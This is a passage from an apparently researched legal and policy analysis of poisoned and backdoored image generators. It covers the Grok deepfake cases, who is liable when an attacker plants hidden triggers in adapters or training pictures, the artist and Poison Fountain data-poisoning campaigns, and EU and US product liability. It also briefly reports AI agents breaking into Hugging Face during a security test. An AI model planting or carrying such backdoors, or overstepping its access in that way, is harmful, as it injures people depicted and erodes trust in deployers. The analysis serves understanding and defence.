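The European Commission's investigation was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. X had sent the Commission three annual reports on the risks of its service. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week. In France, police and prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider criminal investigation, according to the encyclopedia article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*. In the Netherlands, a court threatened xAI in March with a penalty of €100,000 a day if it kept producing such images. That figure comes from King Law, an American firm that is looking for clients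 to sue xAI.

California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI over sexual images made with Grok on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later, his office sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop, Digital Policy Alert reports. Three teenage girls filed another case against the company in March, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a further proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reuses abusive images as training data. If that is true, the company would have contaminated its own model, though without a trigger or an outside attacker.

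xAI has lost at least two early rulings. A federal judge in California refused to pause one proposed class action or move it to Texas, as reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The company also failed to block a Minnesota law that has banned nudification services since 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable for the pictures.

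### What a backdoor might cost a company

Microsoft and Google both withdrew the faulty feature quickly, and the worst of the publicity passed within days or weeks. X and xAI left much of theirs running and were still facing investigations and lawsuits in December. With only three cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the companies' responses and how much from the harm itself, which was much worse with Grok. But a company that discovered a backdoor and took the model offline would probably fare more like Google.

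Even that estimate is probably too high for a typical backdoor. These three failures are well known because they became scandals. Each involved a famous company and pictures or messages that anyone could reproduce and post. Most strange pictures cause no scandal. If a backdoor in a small company's service sent an insulting cartoon to a few dozen people, the company might lose some customers and never appear in the news.

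A backdoor could do more damage if the company couldn't find it. Google was able to identify its mistake from public examples and stop generating pictures of people. A company that receives complaints about obscene pictures, but can't tell which words produce them, may have to withdraw the whole model or leave users exposed while it searches. For a small service built on one image model, a long withdrawal could do more harm than the bad publicity.

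### Would people blame a sabotaged company less?

Research on corporate crises suggests that the public would place little blame on a company whose image generator was poisoned by outsiders, at least at first. Coombs (2007), in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis*, groups product tampering by outsiders with natural disasters and false rumours, where the public tends to see the organisation as another victim and holds it only weakly responsible. Accidents bring somewhat more blame, and failures that the organisation could have prevented bring the most. In all three groups, people are less forgiving if the organisation has had similar crises before.

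A company can escape blame and still suffer from the fear that its product is unsafe. The classic example is Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In 1982, someone put cyanide into capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. The company recalled about 31 million bottles and introduced packaging that would reveal tampering. Tylenol's market share collapsed but largely recovered within about a year. Johnson & Johnson lost a great deal of money, although few people thought it was at fault.

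Data breaches are a closer comparison, since in both cases an outsider attacks a computer system that a company should have protected. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that companies' share prices fell by about 0.6% on average on the day a breach became public, and that the effect soon faded. But share prices measure investors' expectations, and customers may feel differently.

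Some cases are also far more costly than the average. In 2017, hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax by using a weakness that the company could have repaired months earlier. Its shares lost about a third of their value within days, and it later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims. American prosecutors eventually charged four members of China's military with the theft, but most public anger had been about Equifax's failure to make the repair.

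Sabotage is therefore a good excuse only for a company that took reasonable care. A developer whose trusted employee secretly replaced the weights might get some sympathy. A service that ran strangers' adapters without testing them would look more like Equifax, particularly now that published experiments have shown the danger. Similarly, many people blamed Microsoft for making its chatbot Tay so easy to attack, even though they knew that users had attacked it.

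None of this research concerns poisoned AI models, and people may judge them differently. They might find it hard to imagine how someone could tamper with a model, or they might assume that a company fully controls what its AI produces. A survey experiment could test this by showing people the same offensive picture from the same service and varying only the explanation: sabotage, an honest mistake or neglected safeguards.

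### When nobody can tell sabotage from a fault

The public can consider the cause only if someone can establish it, and both sides have reasons to mislead. A person who plants a logo in an adapter can plausibly claim that the model learned it from ordinary training pictures, because untampered models also sometimes draw a brand's logo when the prompt contains a word associated with the brand. If the logo appeared unusually often, that would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove intent by itself.

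A company may be tempted to blame an unknown saboteur for its own fault, especially when nobody else can inspect the model's weights. A convincing claim of sabotage would need evidence that outsiders could check, such as an earlier copy of the model that behaves normally and records of who changed the data or weights.

xAI has already given an explanation of this general kind. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company attributed this to an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, which it said had broken its internal rules. It didn't name the person responsible, so the public had to take its word for what had happened. xAI then published Grok's standing instructions so that people could check them for later changes. That remedy would not expose a backdoor, because the tampering would be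 in the weights.

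## Can the person who plants the poison be held responsible?

Someone who poisons an image generator could be held responsible under existing laws, but no prosecutor or company is publicly known to have taken anyone to court for poisoning a generative model. Lawyers therefore have to rely on statutes written for other attacks. These apply much more clearly to some attackers than to others. For example, they fit someone who sends a harmful file to other people by uploading a tampered adapter to a sharing platform better than a website owner who keeps altered pictures on their own site, which sends them out only when a crawler requests them.

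### Computer damage laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, makes it an offence to get information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, predicted that the Supreme Court would interpret this offence narrowly. It did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people exceed their authorisation only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, which neither the uploader nor the website owner does.

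An article in Lawfare argues that tricking an AI system into generating forbidden content can be unauthorised access, because the user gets round a restriction in the code. On that theory, an attacker who typed a secret trigger into a company's service could commit that offence even if planting the backdoor wasn't an offence.

Laws against damaging computers fit the planting itself better. The table covers the CFAA's damage offence, section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, which sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law.

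| Law | Act | Permission | State of mind | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | no authorisation for the damage | knowing transmission and intent to damage | impaired integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information |
| UK | any act in relation to a computer | the act is unauthorised, and the person knows it | intent to impair a computer, program or data, or recklessness about it | none has to occur |
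| EU | entering, transmitting, altering or damaging data, among other things | no right to do it | intent | a seriously hindered system, or damaged or altered data; states may exclude minor cases |

The uploader clearly transmits something, since the file goes to the platform and then to its users. Intent would also be fairly easy to show for a payload like a phishing link, which is hard to explain as an accident. Damage would be harder to show, because a defence lawyer could say that the adapter does exactly what its weights make it do, that the user's other files are unchanged, and that deleting the adapter solves the problem. A prosecutor could reply that the generator has lost its integrity while the adapter is loaded, because it puts phishing links in its pictures.

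American courts have sometimes interpreted damage broadly. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe a case in which a flood of calls and emails counted as damage because it reduced a company's ability to use its systems. They add that an attacker must usually have caused at least $5,000 in total damage, endangered people or targeted many computers. A platform that had to investigate and clean up its online generator might easily lose $5,000, but a few hobbyists who deleted a file would not.

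British prosecutors would have an easier task, because recklessness is enough and they don't have to prove that the attack impaired anything. The reasoning in *DPP v Lennon* (2006) would also weaken a defence that users agreed to load the file. In that case, a teenager had sent a former employer some five million emails, and the High Court held that people who accept email don't consent to messages meant to disrupt their systems. By the same reasoning, someone who downloads an adapter for its drawing style hasn't agreed to a hidden payload.

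### Why the crawler makes the case harder

Damage is the easier part to prove against the website owner, because altered pictures that work make the developer's model worse and may make expensive retraining necessary. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning probably violates the CFAA's damage provision, but they were considering a user who sends the poison to a service, as Twitter users did with Tay. Here, the developer's own program fetched the pictures without being asked, so it's disputed whether the website owner transmitted anything, did anything unauthorised or meant to cause damage.

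del Principe, in *How Researchers Are Helping Artists Poison AI Scrapers*, asks whether knowing that a developer might take a picture amounts to "knowingly" causing its transmission. The statute does cover people who cause a transmission without carrying it out themselves, and anyone who uses a tool like Nightshade expects crawlers to come. On the other hand, every web page is there for visitors to fetch, and the developer chose to fetch this one.

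Authorisation is just as uncertain. The developer allowed its crawler to collect pictures but never agreed to damage. Calo and colleagues imagined a similar problem, in which a lender invites the public to submit and rate pictures of risky behaviour. Some teenagers send in thousands of skateboarding pictures rated as cautious, and one of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan. The teenagers could be guilty of planting a hidden flaw, or they could just have followed the lender's badly designed rules. In a real case, a federal court refused to apply the CFAA to a man who won money from a poker machine by pressing buttons in an order that exposed a fault. The website owner's position is stronger than the teenagers' because the owner didn't submit anything to the developer.

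An artist who warns visitors that the pictures are altered and tells crawlers to stay away can say they intended to prevent copying. That claim would be much less convincing from someone who bought a lapsed domain because a public dataset listed its pictures, as Carlini and colleagues showed an attacker could do. Applying the EU rules is also difficult because the developer's own training program, not the website owner, altered the model's weights.

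### Fraud

Fraud generally requires a dishonest false statement made to get money or property or, in Britain, to cause someone else to lose it. An uploader who describes a tampered adapter as a clean copy of a popular one and uses it to send people to a phishing site probably meets that test. Someone who hides a logo for fun may not, since nobody has lost any money.

The website owner may not have made a false statement. A Nightshade picture of a dog does show a dog, and its caption is accurate. Leaving pictures on the web would most clearly be part of a fraud if a copyright owner later used them to set up a lawsuit. In the scenario Wang and colleagues tested, the owner knows which web addresses the developer downloads from and plants the pictures there. Suing the developer while hiding this could be an attempt to get money by deceiving the court. The planted pictures would also give the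 developer a strong defence.

A company that paid for hidden logos might break advertising rules even if it hadn't committed fraud. The Chinese newsletter datayuan, in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, reports that Chinese enforcement guidance from 2024 requires clear labels on AI-generated advertisements, and that regulators treat paying to plant false content for chatbots as illegal. Its examples involve text, but an unlabeled logo in a generated picture raises the same objection.

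### Offences tied to the picture

Prosecutors might not need a computer damage law if the payload produces child abuse images. Anyone who trained it on real images of abuse would have had to possess them, which is a serious crime in the US and Britain even if the backdoor never worked. In 2025, the British government proposed a separate offence of making or supplying an image generator designed to produce such images. An adapter made for that purpose would fit the description even if no one had used it.

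With fake intimate pictures of adults, liability depends more on who did what. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such a picture of an identifiable person without consent. Someone who uploads a poisoned adapter hasn't published a picture. But under general federal law, a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act can be punished as if they had done it themselves, so acting through an innocent user isn't a complete defence. Ordinary nudity or a hateful cartoon is often legal, particularly in the US, however much it upsets the person who receives it.

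If the uploader gives a secret trigger to people who then make illegal pictures, a prosecutor could charge the uploader with aiding the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that this usually requires proof that the defendant wanted the crime to succeed, not merely that they knew about it. It contrasts Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff edited prostitution adverts to disguise them, with FedEx, which shipped parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for other customers. Prosecutors won convictions against Backpage executives but dropped the FedEx case during the trial. Someone who builds a secret trigger for illegal pictures and sells it to people who want them looks much more like Backpage than FedEx.

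### Terms and contracts

The uploader has an account and has agreed to the platform's terms, so the platform can remove the file, close the account and perhaps sue for its losses. Breaking those terms isn't usually a crime in itself. Perkins Coie's *CFAA Decision May Raise Bar on Scraping Liability* describes *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which a court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) doesn't prohibit scraping public parts of a website, even when this breaks the site's terms.

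Claire Tanner of Monash University says in an article carried by Stuff (2026) that interfering with an AI model would probably breach the AI company's terms of service. Those terms can bind only people who have accepted them. A website owner who has never used the company's products has no contract with it, and even one with an account may have agreed only to rules about using the service.

A contractor who supplies poisoned pictures for fine-tuning is easier to hold responsible. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, recommends that customers ask for warranties about data integrity and state in the contract who pays if the AI system causes harm. A customer with such a warranty may be able to claim without proving that the supplier poisoned the data deliberately.

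### Artists who poison their own work

Many people who poison pictures for crawlers to collect are artists. *"I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender"* (2026), a study of queer artists, distinguishes data strikes, in which people remove or withhold their work, from data poisoning. It reports that fan fiction writers have done both, and that some wrote sexual stories to poison training data.

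Ben Zhao, who leads the team behind Nightshade, argues in Scientific American that poisoning could make unlicensed scraping so slow and expensive that companies would prefer to pay for pictures. On this view, poisoning burdens only those who copy without permission. Bick, a lawyer, describes poisoning as legal self-help. Yacura (2024) points out that artists have few other remedies, since OpenAI's opt-out form applies only to future datasets. Artists also have no obvious duty to give strangers clean training data. Del Principe asks whether, if poisoning were illegal, artists would have to keep their pictures safe for AI models to read.

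Critics reply that poisoning also harms other people. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* warns that the public may have to cope with unreliable models if companies fail to fix the damage. Eric Hal Schwartz makes a similar point about collateral damage in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Researchers and small developers could suffer most, because they often rely on public datasets and can't easily afford to build a cleaning tool. An artist who poisons a picture to keep a large company from using it also makes it unsafe for a university project, unless they supply a separate clean copy.

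The seriousness of this objection depends on what the model does. *Data Poisoning as Resistance* (Schoettner, 2026) cites Laurynas Adomaitis and Rajvardhan Oak, who argued in 2023 that poisoning can be justified against facial recognition but not in medicine, where it could harm patients. An image generator that draws a cat when asked for a dog is much closer to the facial recognition case. Artists therefore have a fairly strong moral case when they alter only their own work, say so publicly and aim to stop copying. That case doesn't extend to planting a hidden payload, which wouldn't warn developers away and could insult or deceive people who never copied anything.

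The protection may also be weaker than artists think. Brown Political Review argues that Glaze and Nightshade can give artists a false sense of security and encourage them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. It adds that an artist who acts alone won't meaningfully damage a large model. This would help the artist in court, because a developer would struggle to prove that one person's pictures had caused it any loss.

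### The 2026 movement to poison AI

Some campaigners want to damage AI models in general, not just protect their own work. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages for crawlers to find. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data consist of computer code with deliberate errors, so the target is language models. According to an unnamed source, members of the project work for major American AI companies.

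The movement had grown by August, when Schwartz described it as both a protest and a real security concern. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* (2026) notes that organisations now also poison their own content to control how AI systems use it.

Poison Fountain's organisers would find it hard to deny intent. They write on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", whereas an artist can say that they only want to be left alone. A prosecutor would still have to address the fact that the crawlers fetch the data themselves. Tanner says that American or British computer misuse laws may apply to people who poison AI data, but calls their legal position unclear. She also raises the possibility that poisoning could be justified civil disobedience, but that moral argument wouldn't necessarily help anyone in court. No lawsuit, prosecution or formal legal threat against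 the movement is publicly known.

### The nearest court cases

The closest American prosecution involved ordinary malware. In early 2024, Ryan Kramer, a Californian, posted a program online that supposedly made AI art but gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it. According to 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*, he targeted users of ComfyUI, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. One victim worked for Disney, and Kramer used that person's account to take about 1.1 terabytes of company data (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*). He admitted accessing a computer to obtain information and threatening to damage one, and MyNewsLA reports that he was sentenced to one year and three months. The same charges wouldn't fit someone who released a poisoned adapter but gained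 no access to anyone's computer and made no threats.

In one of two Chinese cases involving insiders, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024 for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he sabotaged its model training (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024)). TechNode (2024) reports that the company accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy about how it allocated resources. No ruling is publicly known. The claim is about interference with training, not poisoned data or a hidden trigger.

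In the other case, a Beijing engineer did go to prison. He deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data, including models that turn text into 3D objects, to free up server space for personal use. A court also ordered him to pay damages, according to OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). 0dev's *Beijing Engineer Sentenced to Five Years* gives the sentence as five years and ten months, and calls it the city's first criminal case over the destruction of AI models. The case shows that a court can treat a generative model as property worth protecting, but deletion is much easier to prove than a subtle change in a model's behaviour.

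### Finding the author, proving the cause and collecting the money

An employer can check which staff had access to a model, but a platform may know only an uploader's email and IP addresses, either of which can be false or belong to someone else. The uploader may also live in a country that won't help investigators. The FBI did identify Kramer, who pretended to belong to a Russian group of political hackers called NullBulge, but that case involved a huge theft from Disney. Police are less likely to make the same effort over an unwanted logo in generated images.

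Once investigators have a suspect, they need to connect that person's work to the model's behaviour. If the suspect made an adapter, they can run the base model with and without it and compare the pictures. That would show what the adapter does, but not whether its author knew. The author might say that someone else supplied the poisoned training pictures, so drafts, messages and payments could be more useful evidence than the weights.

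The developer would need a record of exactly which pictures from the web it used. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the suspect's pictures and see whether the problem disappears, but this could be extremely expensive for a large base model. If thousands of artists had altered pictures of dogs, the problem might remain whichever artist's work the developer left out. A developer that sued an artist would also have to prove that it had copied the artist's pictures, and the artist could then use that proof in a copyright claim.

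Even a successful claim may bring in little money. ByteDance's demand drew attention in China partly because it was so large for a case against an intern. Many people who share adapters are hobbyists, and a company that had spent millions retraining a model would be unlikely to recover much from one of them. Users and people shown in the pictures would face the same problem, which gives them a reason to sue a company instead.

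## Which company would have to answer for the harm?

No published court ruling has decided who must pay when a poisoned image generator harms someone. Rulings on related problems suggest that the deployer would have the weakest defence, because it chose the system's parts and could have checked the picture. In comments summarised by Stanford Law School, Mark Lemley says liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. The deployer may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model, though much depends on what fine-tuning the deployer did.

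The outcome also depends on who is claiming and what they have lost. In an invented case, a garden shop subscribes to an online design tool. The company behind the tool (the deployer) uses a base model from a large developer and a free adapter from a hosting platform. The shop's owner asks for a poster of a woman planting tulips, and the tool posts the result straight to the shop's social media page, as it does every week. The picture is a sexually explicit image of a real local teacher, with a sportswear company's logo behind her, and it stays up for three hours.

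The teacher is badly distressed, the shop loses customers, and screenshots with the sportswear logo spread online. Tests show that the adapter contains a backdoor. Its author, who uses only a username, blames a free picture collection that somebody else must have poisoned.

### Negligence

The main basis for a claim in American law is negligence, the general rule that people must take reasonable care not to injure others. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that negligence law already applies to AI developers without a special law. The teacher would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her harm, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

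To decide what care is reasonable, American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that one adapter in 5,000 has a backdoor that will hurt someone, that a test finds half of these backdoors, and that the average harm is $500,000. Testing an adapter is then worth up to $50. A deployer would look careless for skipping a $10 test, but not for skipping a two-day examination by a specialist.

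A filter on finished pictures would cost even less per picture and would catch most nudity, whether or not anyone knew about the backdoor. If the deployer had no such filter, that would probably be the teacher's best evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat failing to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.

To prove causation, the teacher must usually show that the harm wouldn't have happened if the company had taken proper care. A nudity filter would probably have stopped this picture. It wouldn't have stopped a poster showing only tulips and the sportswear logo, so a brand complaining about such a poster couldn't rely on the lack of a filter. The base model's developer could run the same prompt without the adapter and show that the result was harmless.

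The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts are often more lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 appeal ruling that allowed a court to infer the cause when carelessness had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that accident then happened.

### Does the attacker's crime let the companies off?

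Each company could reply that the real cause was an unknown person who poisoned the pictures. This argument relies on what lawyers call an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between carelessness and harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse block a claim only if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it.

A deployer that loads strangers' adapters would now find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, since researchers have been publishing backdoor attacks on image generators since 2022 and have run poisoned adapters on two major platforms. Its best defense would be that nobody has documented a real victim, so the danger looked theoretical. The outcome could vary by state. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability pliable, and some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse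 because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

Courts are more willing to impose a duty when crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation keeping anthrax must take care that nobody steals it and kills people with it. By contrast, courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. A drawing adapter is far less dangerous than anthrax, but a deployer that runs one for thousands of customers has more control over what happens next than a car dealer does.

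A pending case may show how much a court expects an AI company to foresee. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns what OpenAI's own systems did, so a ruling wouldn't settle whether a company must foresee sabotage by outsiders.

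### Losses that negligence often doesn't cover

A company can be careless, cause a foreseeable loss and still owe nothing, because negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. Under the economic loss rule, someone who has lost only money usually can't recover it through a negligence claim. One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. The shop would have to rely mainly on its contract with the deployer, because its lost sales are purely financial. The sportswear company faces the same rule but has no such contract.

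The teacher's claim is stronger but still uncertain, because courts allow claims for distress without physical injury only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". For example, he argues that under existing negligence law, no one would have to compensate a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent, or a child to whom a model talks in a highly sexualised way.

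He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. The teacher's case fits this idea fairly well, since a person who knowingly posted such a picture could be committing a crime. But her lawyers would be asking a court to extend the law.

For now, she might do better with a claim over her likeness. Many states let people sue when a business uses their image in advertising without permission, and some of these claims don't require proof of carelessness. The shop would be the most obvious defendant because it was the shop's advertisement. That seems harsh on an owner who asked for a picture of tulips, although the owner let the tool post pictures nobody had looked at.

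In *Whodunit?*, Pearson suggests protecting people in the shop's position by shielding all users of AI from negligence claims, while leaving them liable for harm they cause recklessly or on purpose. His example is an elderly blogger who unwittingly publishes a scandalous story that an AI system made up. The shield would push claims towards the companies that can prevent the problem, but the teacher would have nobody to sue if those companies had gone bankrupt.

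### Should companies pay even if they were careful?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule is attractive here because the teacher did nothing wrong, gained nothing from the tool and can't inspect the weights for evidence. The deployer profits from the tool and can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. Strict liability would also give the deployer a reason to look for precautions that no court had thought to require.

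Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, mainly because general strict liability would make developers pay for too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might withhold a model that helps many honest people, because it would bear the full cost of the thefts but receive only part of the model's benefits.

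Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is closer to the garden shop. A developer supplies a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He argues that the developer shouldn't have to pay unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. The same argument would protect a developer if a stranger later combined its clean base model with a poisoned adapter. It protects the deployer much less, because the deployer chose the adapter and knows what the tool is for. Strict liability for deployers alone would therefore avoid much of his objection.

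He accepts that victims may struggle to prove carelessness, and suggests that when a model obviously malfunctions, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. A tougher version would make the company prove that it had been careful. Producing pornography in response to a request for tulips would be a very clear malfunction. In practice, the teacher would then be nearly as well off as under strict liability, but the deployer could still win by showing that it had tested the adapter and run a good filter that missed the picture.

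Both systems can discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating their models' risks because the results could be used against them in court. A deployer that never tests its adapters has no doubtful results to hand over to a future claimant. The malfunction rule would reduce this advantage, since the teacher could reach a jury without the company's records. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone isn't enough and that governments or independent experts need to check developers' work in advance.

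### Is an image generator a product?

American product liability law makes sellers answer for defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Whether it covers software is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that it usually did not, unless the software was part of a physical object. Some judges have since treated software as a product. Ramakrishnan cites two rulings from 2025, one by a Missouri appeal court on the Lyft ride-hailing app and one by a federal judge in Florida on a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The company agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026.

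If other courts follow them, the deployer would be the natural defendant, because it sells the tool. The adapter's author gave the file away, and Ramakrishnan thinks a free release without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, which applies to people who sell or distribute products commercially. Negligence law may still apply. Courts have also been reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component responsible when someone else builds it into a defective product, which could protect the developer. Product liability wouldn't help the shop much, because it usually doesn't cover purely financial losses either.

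A California law passed in 2025 prevents defendants, including the deployer, from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The deployer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the attacker caused the harm.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided, but not from claims over information they helped create.

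The hosting platform has a good defence under Section 230 if it only stored the adapter, because the author provided the file. A complaint that the platform should have removed it looks very much like a complaint about publishing. But Civitai and Liblib also run adapters in their own online generators. If the picture had come from one of those, the platform would have been a deployer too, and Section 230 would probably protect it much less. Section 230 also has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a trade mark claim by the sportswear company.

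The deployer would have to argue that the explicit picture was somebody else's information. It couldn't plausibly say that the shop had provided it, because the prompt mentioned only a woman and tulips. It might say that the attacker provided it by hiding the payload in the adapter. But the deployer's computers made a new picture. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeal court held that a service loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated content, but he was only speculating. The deployer's defence looks weak, though courts haven't settled the question.

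### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old rules would normally apply to a tool already on sale before then, though a substantially changed later version could fall under the new ones.

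The directive settles most of the argument about software, because its introduction, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or online. It also treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The teacher wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but she would have to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it.

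A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and how the product might be affected by other products that the manufacturer could expect people to use with it. A tool that loads strangers' files without testing them could be defective on both grounds.

The deployer might reply that the harm came from the picture, and that information isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court used similar reasoning to reject a product liability claim over bad health advice in a printed newspaper. The teacher could answer that her complaint is about the software, which did something it should never do. No court has yet ruled on either argument under the new directive.

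Several rules would make her case easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

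The attacker's crime is a much weaker defence here than in American negligence law. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it can then try to recover the money from the attacker.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This is often called the state-of-the-art defence, and it depends on what was known anywhere, not just inside the company. The deployer couldn't argue that backdoors were unknown, but it might argue that no existing method could have found this one. That argument would be difficult to make if a word as common as "tulips" triggered the backdoor. Member states may limit this defence for some kinds of product.

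Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The exemption would probably protect a hobbyist who shared an adapter for free, but not a deployer who built the same file into a paid tool. A developer that releases its weights for free to attract paying customers may not qualify either, and some licences restrict use too much to count as open source. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) adds that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity.

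The narrow definition of damage may matter more than all these rules. The directive compensates individuals for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to their property, unless they use it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. Damage to reputation, loss of privacy and purely financial loss don't create a claim by themselves. The teacher could claim if a doctor diagnosed depression, for example, but probably not for humiliation alone. She might instead use EU data protection law, which allows compensation for non-material harm. The shop and the sportswear company would get nothing from the directive for lost sales or a damaged reputation.

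An AI Liability Directive might have helped them, because it would have made carelessness easier to prove in claims under national law, including claims by companies. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

In the EU, a hosting platform that only stores other people's material generally isn't liable for it until it knows the material is illegal. But under the new directive, an online marketplace can become liable if it appears to be the seller and can't promptly name a responsible company in the EU.

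### Who made the picture?

Many disputes about AI output depend on whether the law treats the company or the user as having produced it. The ruling closest to a case of an unwanted payload is the English High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty sells photographs and puts watermarks containing its trade marks on the preview copies. Some versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on such copies and sometimes added the watermarks to new pictures. No attacker was involved, but the users hadn't asked for the marks and didn't want them.

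Stability AI argued that users controlled the model through their prompts. When questioned, its barrister accepted that calling the user completely in control was an overstatement. An expert witness, Professor Farid, explained that users choose what to ask for but have no control over the training data or the filters. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that only Stability had any meaningful control over whether a watermark appeared, because it had chosen the training pictures and could have removed the watermarked ones. The licence terms, which made users responsible for their output, didn't change that.

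She distinguished unwanted watermarks from pornography or violent pictures that a user deliberately requests. By the same reasoning, someone who typed a secret key to get a forbidden picture would look responsible for it, but the garden shop would not. Nor would the base model's developer look responsible in the shop's case, since it never trained on the poisoned pictures. The deployer is closer to Stability's position because it chose the adapter and could have filtered the results.

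The judgment also shows how a company can avoid responsibility for someone else's release. Stability had paid for the computing behind the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and its website linked to the download pages, but a university research group, CompVis, had put the files there. The judge held Stability responsible for offering the model through its own services, but not for CompVis's release. Getty had expressly given up any argument that the two were jointly liable, so another case could end differently. A platform or company that merely links to a poisoned adapter could still cite this part of the ruling in its defence.

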